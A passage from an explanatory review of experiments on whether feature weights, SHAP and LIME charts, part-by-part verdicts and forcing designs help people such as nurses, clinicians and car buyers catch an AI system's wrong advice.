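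A general discount of this kind is useful, but it reduces the influence of right and wrong advice alike. Knowing the weights could let operators be more selective. If they learned that the aid paid too little attention to an aircraft's speed, for instance, they could overrule it when the speed was suspicious and accept its answer otherwise. To find out which kind of information helped, an experiment would need to tell some people only how accurate the aid is and others only how it uses the cues. It would also need to count rejections of wrong answers separately from rejections of right ones.

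#### An automated air-traffic judge

*Human-Automated Judge Learning* (Bass and Pritchett, 2008) adapted Hammond's conflict experiment by replacing one of the two people with a machine. *A LAMSTAR Network-Based Human Judgment Analysis* (Yoon, He and Bolton, 2016) later reused some of the data and described the task. Each participant saw their own aircraft in the centre of a cockpit display. Another aircraft approached at the same altitude, and after 15 to 30 seconds the participant judged the probability that the two would come within five nautical miles of each other. The computer could calculate the correct probability from the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings and the known errors in each.

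The 16 participants went through three phases, which Bass sets out in the newsletter:

- **Training.** Participants learned to make the judgement without the automated judge.
- **Interactive learning.** They gave a judgement, saw the automated judge's and then gave a revised one.
- **Prediction.** They gave their own judgement and predicted what the automated judge's would be.

The difference between the two judges' answers measured conflict, and the participant's revision measured compromise. The last phase tested whether people had come to understand the automated judge. Agreement can't measure this, because someone may accept an AI system's answers without being able to predict them, or predict them perfectly but reject many of them.

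Bass and Pritchett also trained some participants with noise in the sensor readings, and showed some participants information about the automated judge's strategy during the experiment. Showing the strategy affected both conflict and compromise, but Bass and Pritchett do not list greater accuracy among its effects. Participants learned from the automated judge over time, and those who were better at the task could predict the judge better.

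The experiment was too small to rule out such an effect. If the groups were equal, eight people saw the strategy and eight didn't. A comparison of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, and most feedback has much smaller effects. The experiment does show that information about an automated judge's strategy can change how people deal with disagreement, but that is different from helping them find the judge's errors.

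The automated judge's answers may have taught participants something even without an explanation. In an earlier report, *Human-Automated Judgment Learning*, Bass and Pritchett (2002) found that men did better than women before seeing the automated judge's answers, and that the difference disappeared afterwards. With so few participants, this may reflect the individuals more than their sex. Even so, an experiment on explained advice needs a comparison group that sees the same advice without the explanation.

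The 2002 report also mentions a trend, weaker than its main findings, for better judges to overestimate how close their answers were to the automated judge's. If experienced nurses make the same mistake, they may assume that an AI system shares their reasons and fail to look for the patients it handles differently. Bass and Pritchett (2009), in *Human–Automated Judgment Learning*, therefore distinguish actual from assumed similarity. A weight display might correct this particular mistake, since a nurse could see that the system puts over half its weight on a cue she hardly uses.

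Weights may also describe the automated judgement in such a comparison better than the human one. Yoon and colleagues fitted a regression and a small neural network to the judgements that six participants made during training. The neural network reproduced the participants' judgements better, while the regression suited the true probabilities better. Participants may therefore have been combining the information in ways that a single set of weights couldn't capture, and a nurse shown her own weights might reasonably object that they don't describe how she thinks.

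#### Predicting another judge

The prediction phase draws on an older distinction in Hammond's work. Dhami and Mumpower separate learning *about* another person (becoming able to predict their answers) from learning *from* them (getting better at the task). In an early experiment, pairs of people could predict each other's answers quite well, and they learned more about partners who were more reliable.

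AI systems are often very consistent, so people should find them relatively easy to learn about. In the invented example, someone who knew the AI system's weights and applied them perfectly could predict its ratings with a correlation of 0.98. But someone who then adopted those ratings would be less accurate than the nurse was originally.

### Whether an overseer would have the true weights

Todd and Hammond, Newton and the two Balzer teams found that people benefit from task information. The experimenters could provide it because they had designed the task or had data on the right answers. A hospital that knew the true weights could show them to the nurse, but it could also put them into a formula. In the invented example, her accuracy with the true weights was 0.72, while a formula that applied them perfectly would reach 0.90.

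So task information tends to be available where an overseer needs it least, because people who know the true weights well enough to correct an AI system's judgements can usually fix the system or replace it.

Feedback about cue weights could help when the AI is a general-purpose system that nobody has adjusted to the task, like the language models in Weller and Barkett's credit study. A bank could calculate from its repayment records how strongly each fact about an applicant predicts repayment, and a loan officer who had those weights could see that a model was relying on the wrong facts. The bank might prefer to stop using the model for this purpose, but the weights would help until it did.

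In the newsletter, Skånér describes two studies of how doctors diagnose heart failure. In the second, the patients came from a cardiology clinic so that their diagnoses would be more reliable. An enlarged heart seemed to be a more important sign than the doctors realised, and the classical symptoms less important. Only about a third of the participants, who were doctors, specialists and medical students, relied mainly on heart enlargement, and they made better diagnoses. The others could learn from seeing the true weights, and might then better notice when an AI system made the mistake they had been making.

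Even a good table of true weights can mislead when the AI system uses cues that the table leaves out. Suppose the system also uses laboratory results, but the hospital has calculated true weights only for breathing rate, heart rate and blood pressure. If the system gives breathing rate little weight, it may be underweighting an important sign, or it may be relying on a blood test that gives the same information more precisely. The nurse can't tell which from the weights on the three shared cues.

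True weights also go out of date. If a ward starts taking patients after a different kind of surgery, blood pressure may become a better or worse sign of trouble than it was. An AI system trained on the old records and a table calculated from them will then make similar mistakes, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Only new outcomes can reveal the change, so a hospital has reason to keep collecting them even though they are a poor way to teach individual nurses.

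An overseer may recognise a wrong weight without knowing the right one. If a display showed that an AI system treated very fast breathing as reassuring, the nurse would know that something was wrong. A loan officer could likewise object to any weight on an applicant's sex. In such cases, showing the AI system's weights alone could help people catch errors, because they already have the task information they need. None of the experiments on automated aids tested this separately.

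This kind of check works best for large mistakes, and even then it can produce false alarms. For example, a patient's pulse can rise because of illness or agitation. A good formula might count a fast pulse as worrying, then subtract something if the patient is agitated to allow for the harmless part of the increase. Anyone who read the negative weight on agitation as a claim that agitated patients are safer would think it was a mistake. Small differences in weight are even harder to judge. Few nurses could say confidently whether blood pressure should account for 20 or 35 per cent of a rating.

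The difficulty is greatest when the AI system is better at the task than anyone who checks it and when outcomes are rare or unknown. The system's weights may then be the best available account of the task, but the overseer has no independent way to find their errors. She might do better to ask about one case at a time, since she may know something about a particular patient even when she can't say how the cues should count in general. She would then need to know how much the patient's normal blood pressure contributed to the system's rating of 3, which a table of average weights can only suggest.

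## Showing which inputs drove the AI's answer

A feature-importance explanation shows how much each input contributed to an AI system's answer, usually in one particular case. The nurse might see a chart beside the rating of 3, with one bar each for breathing rate, heart rate and blood pressure. Designers hope such a chart will help an overseer notice when the system has reached its answer for a bad reason.

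### Contributions in a simple model

The calculation is easiest when the AI system is just a weighted sum of its inputs, because anyone can read its weights directly. Suppose the nurse's AI system works this way, with the weights from the earlier example. Each cue's contribution is its weight multiplied by the patient's distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. For the patient with very fast breathing, the contributions are:

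| | Distance from average | AI system's weight | Contribution to its rating | Contribution with the true weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Heart rate | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Blood pressure | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.55 | 1.15 |

Blood pressure has by far the largest weight, but it contributes nothing here because this patient's blood pressure is average. Breathing rate would have the longest bar on the chart. The nurse also thinks breathing rate matters most, so the chart might well reassure her. But that bar should be two and a half times as long, and she can't see the system's mistake from the chart.

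### LIME and SHAP

Many AI systems have no single weight for breathing rate that anyone could read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which explains one answer from such a system by fitting a simple model around it. On the ward, it would work roughly like this:

1. Software makes many altered copies of the patient's record, with slightly different breathing rates, heart rates and blood pressures.
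2. The AI system rates every copy.
3. The software fits a weighted sum to those ratings, giving most influence to the copies that are most like the real patient.
4. The chart shows the inputs with the largest weights.

This method resembles policy capturing, which psychologists use to study human judgement, except that the cases are invented variations on a single patient. The software chooses these variations at random, so a second run can produce somewhat different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook such sources of uncertainty.

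The other well-known method is SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players, which here are the inputs. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) explains that the payout is the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction, and that SHAP divides all of it among the inputs, which LIME does not guarantee to do.

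Two inputs are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a different AI system considers only whether breathing is fast and whether blood pressure is low, and gives these ratings:

| | Normal blood pressure | Low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal breathing | 1 | 5 |
| Fast breathing | 3 | 9 |

If all four kinds of patient are equally common, the average rating is 4.5. A patient with fast breathing and normal blood pressure gets a 3, so SHAP divides a difference of −1.5 between the two inputs.

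It does this by revealing the inputs one at a time. Patients with fast breathing have an average rating of 6, so revealing the breathing rate first raises the expected rating from 4.5 to 6. Revealing the normal blood pressure then lowers it to 3. But if blood pressure comes first, the expected rating falls from 4.5 to 2, and fast breathing raises it only from 2 to 3. SHAP averages the two orders:

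| | Fast breathing | Normal blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate revealed first | +1.5 | −3 |
| Blood pressure revealed first | +1 | −2.5 |
| Average | +1.25 | −2.75 |

The two averages add up to −1.5, as they should. With eight inputs there are 40,320 possible orders, so software usually takes shortcuts.

The result depends on the group of patients used for comparison. On a hypothetical second ward, one patient in ten has fast breathing and one in ten has low blood pressure, independently of each other, and the average rating is 1.62. For the same patient, with the same rating of 3, fast breathing now contributes +1.89 and normal blood pressure −0.51. The chart would show normal blood pressure as the main reason for a low rating on the first ward, but fast breathing as the main reason for a high rating on the second.

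If LIME used only copies with a single change, it would give another chart, in which low blood pressure adds 6 to the rating and normal breathing subtracts 2. All these charts describe the system accurately, so a nurse who wants to know which input "mattered most" has to know what the chart compares her patient with.

The methods differ from lens-model weights mainly in the cases they use:

| | Calculated from | What it describes |
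|---|---|---|
| Lens-model weights | The AI system's answers on many real patients | Its average use of each cue |
| A simple model's own weights | Its formula | Its use of each cue for every patient |
| LIME | Its answers on altered copies of one patient | How its answer changes near that patient |
| SHAP | Its answers for one patient and a comparison group | Why that patient's rating differs from the average |

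None of these calculations requires data on what happened to the patient, so a SHAP chart of a bad system would look just as precise as one of a good system. Like the AI system's weights, the chart only describes how the system makes its judgements.

### Transparent models and large mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's weights helps people spot its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with help from a model that calculated each price as a weighted sum of the flat's features. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

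Because of the model's weight on bathrooms, the researchers tested it on an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued this flat at $700,000 more than the same flat with one bathroom, because it did not account for how unusual the combination is. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of a model with only two inputs were the best at predicting its answers. But for the unusual flat, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to a tenth. The test statistics imply that these differences were about 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations.

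The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the flat itself. In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights corrected the model less than the others did, as before. With it, they corrected the model about as much as everyone else. This fits the explanation, but the experiment didn't measure what people looked at.

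The disadvantage also disappeared in the third experiment, where people priced all the flats before they learned they would have a model's help. This suggests that a nurse should rate the patient before she sees the AI system's chart. The researchers had first tried a version in which people priced one flat, saw the model's answer, and then moved on to the next. They dropped it because people who saw the two-input model's weights apparently started to adopt them, and their first estimates moved closer to predictions they had not yet seen. If a nurse did the same, her first rating would be less independent, even if she always gave it before seeing the chart.

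The evidence about large mistakes comes from very few flats, some of which were invented and had no real price. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the model's weights did not significantly change how far people's estimates were from the model's. All the participants were lay people, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms at once.

### Explanations of right and wrong advice

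Many early studies found that people became more accurate when an AI system explained its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in these studies the system was much more accurate than its users. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with help from a system that was right 87 per cent of the time. Explanations could produce this kind of gain simply by making people more likely to accept the system's advice.

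Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI system did about equally well. Their studies had 1,626 users and three tasks. In two of the tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and the system's explanation highlighted the words that LIME had found most influential. The third task used questions from an American law school admission test. No available method could explain the system's answers to these questions well, so the researchers used written arguments based on a preparation book.

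On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI system 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's prediction and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the highlights were right 88 per cent of the time. The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in the other tasks either. But for beer reviews and law school questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI's advice was right and lowered it when the advice was wrong.

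With the book reviews, by contrast, highlighting the words behind the prediction improved performance by 5 per cent when the AI system was wrong. Most of the system's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Participants also learned the right answer after every review, so they may have seen the system make obvious mistakes and started to rely on it less. Similarly, the students in the dot experiment ignored an algorithm on easy items because they could trust their own eyes.

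Everyone in a task judged the same cases, so the results for wrong advice depend on only eight reviews of each kind and seven law school questions. Different errors might have produced different results. Still, the experiment shows how an explanation can persuade people of a wrong answer. A negative review may begin with praise for the beer's colour, and if the system wrongly classes the review as positive, the highlights will direct the reader to that praise. Accuracy did not improve significantly when one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand, and a more convincing explanation would hardly help people when the answer is wrong.

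In a sample of participants who described how they had worked, only about 5 per cent of those who had seen explanations said they used them to test the system's reasoning. About 9 per cent said they used them to read faster.

**Biased predictions in hospital.** In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail, based on their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. Each clinician saw predictions from a standard AI model for three patients and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased for three others. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

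The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Clinicians know that pneumonia is a lung disease, so the heatmap was a clear sign that the model was relying on the wrong features.

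Clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time without AI. The predictions changed their accuracy as follows, in percentage points:

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points, which could have been due to chance. The uncertainty range runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so even at its upper end the heatmaps would have undone less than two thirds of the harm. The results don't suggest that heatmaps made clinicians defer more, since accuracy was slightly higher with heatmaps for both kinds of model.

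Clinicians may have missed the warning because a heatmap shows where the model found something but not what it found. Highlighted bones at the edge of an X-ray could mean that the model was estimating the patient's age, but the highlighting could also look like imprecise colouring. Sarah Jabbour said that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and "what the explanation is communicating".

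Research from 2025 and 2026 gives less reason than earlier work to think that explanations generally make people worse at handling wrong advice, but little reason to think that they make people better at it. As described earlier, Berger, Analytis and colleagues found that explanations had no clear overall effect on discrimination or the tendency to accept advice, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also found no gain in discrimination. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions.

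Reviews suggest much the same, though on limited evidence. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations, but it did not look at right and wrong advice separately. Raees and Papangelis list feature-based explanations among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance, citing two studies. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it reviewed, about 16 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw an AI system's predictions, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw which parts of the scans had influenced those predictions. The second increase was not significant but, as in the beer reviews, a small average change could conceal larger changes in opposite directions.

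### The cost of checking

The best argument for explanations is that they can make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept wrong advice are often making a reasonable choice about how much effort to spend. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people may as well do the task themselves or trust the system.

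A simple calculation shows what an explanation has to achieve. Let *p* be the chance that the AI system is right, *B* the value of a right answer, *s* the effort of solving the problem alone and *k* the effort of checking the system's answer. Suppose that checking reveals every error, that the person then solves the problem correctly, and that everything is in the same units. The choices are worth:

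- accepting the answer: *pB*
- solving the problem alone: *B* − *s*
- checking, and solving only if the answer is wrong: *B* − *k* − (1 − *p*)*s*

Checking is better than accepting when *k* is less than (1 − *p*)(*B* − *s*), and better than solving alone when *k* is less than *ps*. Suppose a right answer is worth ten minutes of someone's effort and the problem takes four minutes to solve. A check is then worthwhile if it takes less than 72 seconds when the system is right 80 per cent of the time, or less than 18 seconds when it is right 95 per cent of the time. So as AI systems improve, people have less reason to check them, unless checks take less effort or errors become more serious.

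Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, people accepted wrong answers less often when the route was highlighted. Their accuracy also rose, according to an exploratory analysis, so they had not simply become more suspicious of every answer. When the system instead gave its route in words ("left, up, right"), people had to trace it themselves, and they accepted wrong answers about as often as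 people given no explanation.

The remaining studies varied how obvious the mistake was and how much people earned for being right. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that condition accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. In the last study, people gave up more pay to see the highlighted route when the maze was harder, and they gave up more for highlights than for written directions.

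This is good evidence that people will catch an AI system's errors when an explanation makes that easy. But each person tested on the largest mazes saw only three or four wrong answers in the main part of the experiment, and the explanations were perfect, in that a route through a wall proved the system's route wrong. A chart of input contributions is also quick to read, but it doesn't settle whether the patient will deteriorate. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that explanations such as SHAP do not necessarily tell users whether a prediction is true.

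### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer, and that describing how the system reached the answer usually doesn't let them do so. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia lets people verify where Einstein was born, but highlighted words in a film review don't let them verify that the whole review is positive, because the words that matter may be elsewhere in the review.

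When people can verify answers, even a very poor AI system is useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who identifies images correctly 80 per cent of the time, helped by a system that is right only 10 per cent of the time. If the person can recognise every right answer from the system, they accept those and work out the rest alone. Their accuracy rises to 82 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

To support the claim, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies and ask whether people with AI help outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five tasks, and people with AI help outperformed both in all five. Of the 24 tasks where they judge that it did not, people with AI help outperformed both in only three, and in those three they also did so when they saw just a recommendation and a confidence score.

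The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and they say that verification is a matter of degree. Their standard of success is also stricter than an overseer needs. Display B in the earlier example would fail it because the overseer using it was still less accurate than the AI system alone, even though the display helped her catch more errors.

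They give two reasons why feature-importance explanations seldom reveal errors. The system may be wrong for a plausible reason, such as praise at the start of a negative review. It may also be right for a bad reason, and someone who notices this may reject a correct answer. Even someone who avoids that mistake has to work out the answer from scratch, so the explanation saves no effort.

No display can verify tonight a prediction about the nurse's patient tomorrow, because some of what happens will depend on chance. But a feature-importance chart can show her an input to check. If most of a low rating comes from a normal breathing rate that a colleague recorded six hours ago, she can count the patient's breaths again in a minute. This would catch errors that come from wrong or outdated inputs, but not from wrong weights.

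### What an overseer needs to know

Displayed weights have sometimes revealed serious mistakes. Bansal and colleagues mention a transparent model of pneumonia in which a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Medical experts suspected an error because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They could tell that the weight should not be negative without knowing how large it should be.

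Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also succeeded in finding a flaw in their own model. They saw that it added $350,000 for every bathroom and realised that it would overprice a small flat with three. Their participants saw the same number and probably also knew that few people want three bathrooms and one bedroom. But the researchers were looking for a weakness and had time to imagine flats that would expose it, while the participants were pricing one flat after another. A hospital might therefore get more from asking a few experienced nurses to study an AI system's weights before the ward starts using it than from showing a chart to every nurse on every shift.

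The eight-input version of the price model also had a sound weight that looked wrong, like the earlier weight on agitation. Its weight on the total number of rooms was negative because it already counted bedrooms and bathrooms separately, and the researchers thought this might have led some participants to distrust the model. To judge an input's weight, an overseer needs to know which other inputs overlap with that input. For a SHAP chart, she also needs to know the comparison group, as with the two wards.

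Knowing the right direction would not help the nurse with her patient, because the AI system already treats fast breathing as a bad sign. It also correctly makes breathing rate the largest contribution and gets the contribution of heart rate exactly right. To spot the error, she would have to know that breathing this fast should add about 1.00 to the rating, not 0.40, and anyone who knew that could rate the patient without the chart. But she does have her own rating, to which breathing rate contributed 1.20.

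## Comparing judgements part by part

A chart of the AI system's reasons shows only one side of a disagreement. If the nurse also records how much each cue adds to her own rating, the software can put the two sets of figures next to each other:

| | Nurse | AI system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Heart rate | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Blood pressure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
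| Total | 1.35 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The whole disagreement comes from breathing rate. The nurse now only has to decide how worrying such fast breathing is, which she may know from experience, instead of whether the patient is a 7 or a 3. The POLICY program of 1973 compared people's weights in a similar way, but over many cases instead of a single patient.

Comparing parts could also let each side contribute where its judgement is better. A car buyer may learn more from photographs than an AI system does, while the system may know more about how mileage affects prices. If they compare only their final answers, one of them has to defer to the other on everything.

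The figures are less exact than they look, because the nurse's judgements vary from day to day. Suppose the software highlights any cue on which she and the AI system differ by at least 0.5. At a consistency of 0.80, her ratings of identical patients have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If that variation comes equally from the three cues, about one patient in twelve would have a false highlight on any given cue where she and the system really agree. If they really agreed on all three cues, nearly a quarter of patients would have at least one false highlight.

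Some designs only show people the AI system's partial judgements. Others require people to give their own answer first, judge the same parts themselves, or correct the system's partial judgements.

### Separate verdicts on used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested the simplest design, in which people see the parts but don't have to judge them. The 240 participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars but were not professional dealers. Each judged whether the asking price was reasonable in 16 listings from a German website. They saw photographs of the car and specifications such as its age and mileage. Three car experts had already decided which prices were reasonable.

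Everyone also saw an overall verdict from the language model GPT-5.1, which was right on 75 per cent of the listings. The researchers had asked the model for two further verdicts, one from the photographs and price alone and one from the specifications and price alone. Half the participants saw these separate verdicts. Half saw a short written explanation of each verdict on their screen. This made four displays, with 60 people using each:

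| | Accuracy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72.1% | 36.3% |
| With an explanation | 63.9% | 71.8% | 40.0% |
| With both | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% |

Explanations raised accuracy by about three percentage points, which passed the researchers' preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025) but would be borderline on a two-sided test. Separate verdicts raised it by about two points, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.074). The experiment could reliably detect only effects of 3.7 points or more, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit. The researchers found no clear sign that separate verdicts helped more when they came with explanations.

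Separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8 to 74.7 per cent and lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent, averaged over the displays with and without explanations. Both changes were significant. Explanations also significantly raised acceptance of right advice, but the fall in rejection of wrong advice, from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, was not significant. A comparison of all four displays at once showed significant differences for right advice but not for wrong advice. The fall in rejection of wrong advice between the plainest and richest displays, from 43.8 to 35.4 per cent, is therefore less certain than the rise in acceptance of right advice, from 67.8 to 77.4 per cent.

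By the signal detection formulas, people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice (d′) was 0.30 with the plainest display and 0.38 with the richest, a difference that chance could easily produce. Their threshold for accepting advice (c) fell from −0.31 to −0.56, so they mainly became readier to accept it. If the AI system had been right only half the time, and people had kept the same acceptance rates for correct and for incorrect advice, the richest display would have raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

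### Why agreement persuaded people

The researchers chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75 per cent of the time whether the photograph and specification verdicts agreed or not. Agreement therefore gave no clue to whether the overall verdict was right, but participants treated it as if it did:

| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts agree** | | |
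| Right advice accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Verdicts conflict** | | |
| Right advice accepted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 46.2% | 46.7% |

The same model produced both verdicts, so they could easily share its mistakes, even though they may look like two opinions when they match. This may have been another case of correlation neglect, but the experiment didn't test that explanation directly.

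Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, found a similar effect when several AI systems agreed. They had 127 people discuss questions in a group chat with three copies of a language model. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three copies opposed them, and least when only one did. In a third version, two copies that had supported the participant switched sides one after the other, and by the end people were more confident than those who had faced a single opponent throughout. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like growing evidence. However, people facing three opponents also read more opposing arguments than people facing one, so agreement may not account for the whole effect.

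Making conflicts visible changed almost nothing in the used-car experiment. The display didn't tell people what a conflict meant, and the explanations didn't help, because each one gave reasons only for its own verdict. The researchers had instructed the model to leave out of the overall explanation any wording that would reveal a conflict. The photograph verdicts also tended to be "reasonable", so participants may have learned to take little notice when one of them differed from the specifications.

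Participants rejected more of the wrong advice on listings where the verdicts conflicted, but they also did so when they couldn't see the conflict. Those listings may have looked more doubtful. The comparison includes only eight listings with wrong advice in each group.

#### The researchers' suggestions

The researchers suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, so that agreement doesn't falsely reassure people. They also suggest telling people how a conflict affects the system's reliability, and explaining why the verdicts differ instead of making a separate case for each.

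The researchers have not tested these designs. Showing only conflicts would help people catch errors only if conflicts make errors more likely, which they had prevented in their experiment. Regular users would probably also learn that a missing breakdown means the verdicts agree, and might find that reassuring. Explaining the conflict seems the most promising of the three designs because it could point people to something they can check. For example, if the specifications suggest a fair price but the photographs suggest damage, a buyer can look more closely at the bodywork.

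The experiment also can't show whether people would learn to use conflict as a warning if it predicted errors, because in this design it never did. Participants couldn't have learned this anyway, since they never found out which prices were reasonable. The researchers didn't record whether people looked at the separate verdicts on each listing, so some may have missed the conflicts altogether.

Participants who knew more about car prices rejected more of the wrong advice. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people need something to compare the parts of the AI system's judgement with. Participants were never asked to form their own view of the photographs or specifications, and they saw the overall verdict from the start.

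### Making people answer first

Cognitive forcing functions are measures that make people stop and think when making a decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI system identified the ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time.

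The researchers tested three forcing designs. In the first, people made the whole decision alone before seeing the AI system's suggestion, and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and another group had no AI help.

When the AI system was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start picked the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time. Forcing designs raised this to 27 per cent and reduced the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 per cent. People without AI did much better, picking the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time.

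Overall accuracy in picking the ingredient was about the same with forcing (57 per cent) as without it (56 per cent). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy when the AI system was right, from roughly 72 to 67 per cent. Some of the improvement in catching errors may therefore have come from people being more cautious about all advice.

The explanations listed the ingredients the AI system had recognised. Whenever the system was wrong, the most important ingredient was missing from the list, which anyone could have noticed by comparing the list with the photograph. People who saw everything at once seldom corrected these mistakes, so people may not check a part of an AI system's judgement even when it contains a visible error.

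Results did not differ significantly between the three forcing designs. Only one required people to commit to an answer, so the experiment doesn't show that committing works better than waiting. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, forcing significantly improved accuracy when the advice was wrong only among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking. Their accuracy rose from 2 to 11 per cent, while the others' rose from 3 to 6 per cent.

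Answering first doesn't stop people from giving up a right answer. In Chen, Luo and Sra's *Engaging with AI* (2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, giving their own answer before seeing the AI system's. People who started with the right answer abandoned it 46 per cent of the time when the system was wrong, and people who started with a wrong answer corrected it 42 per cent of the time when the system was right. Two of the designs tested in the study asked people for their own feedback or put questions to them about the AI system's suggestion. Neither significantly improved accuracy, but only 18 people used each design.

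Similarly, a nurse who records a 7 and then sees the AI system's 3 knows that they disagree, and perhaps by how much, but her first answer doesn't help her work out who is wrong.

### Judging and discussing each part

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a system that had people judge the parts as well. It used invented applications to an American graduate school. For each applicant, the procedure was:

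1. The person moved a slider for each attribute, such as average grade or recommendation letters, to show how much it raised or lowered the chance of admission. The software added these figures to produce the person's overall prediction.
2. The person then saw the AI system's overall prediction and its figure for each attribute, which came from SHAP.
3. A chatbot pointed out the attributes on which they differed most, and the two discussed them. The person could question the AI system's figures or defend their own.
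4. Both could revise their figures, and the person made the final decision.

The AI system revised its figures by a formula. If *A* is its figure for an attribute, *H* is the person's, *U* is the system's uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the person's argument, then:

new figure = [(1 − U)·A + S·H] / [(1 − U) + S]

Suppose the system thinks an applicant's grades add 13 percentage points to the chance of admission and the person thinks they subtract 5. If *U* is 0.2, the system's figure falls from 13 to 7 when *S* is 0.4, and to 4 when *S* is 0.8. A language model set *S* by rating qualities such as the argument's clarity, logic and use of evidence. A well-phrased bad argument could therefore move the system's figure in the wrong direction, and the two sides could come to agree without either becoming more accurate.

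Ma and colleagues tested the system on 153 people who had all been admitted to a graduate programme but may never have judged an application. Some worked with the full system. A comparison group made an overall prediction, saw the AI system's prediction with the same kind of explanation, and then decided. The rest worked alone.

| | Explained advice | Discussion of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.4% | 59.8% |
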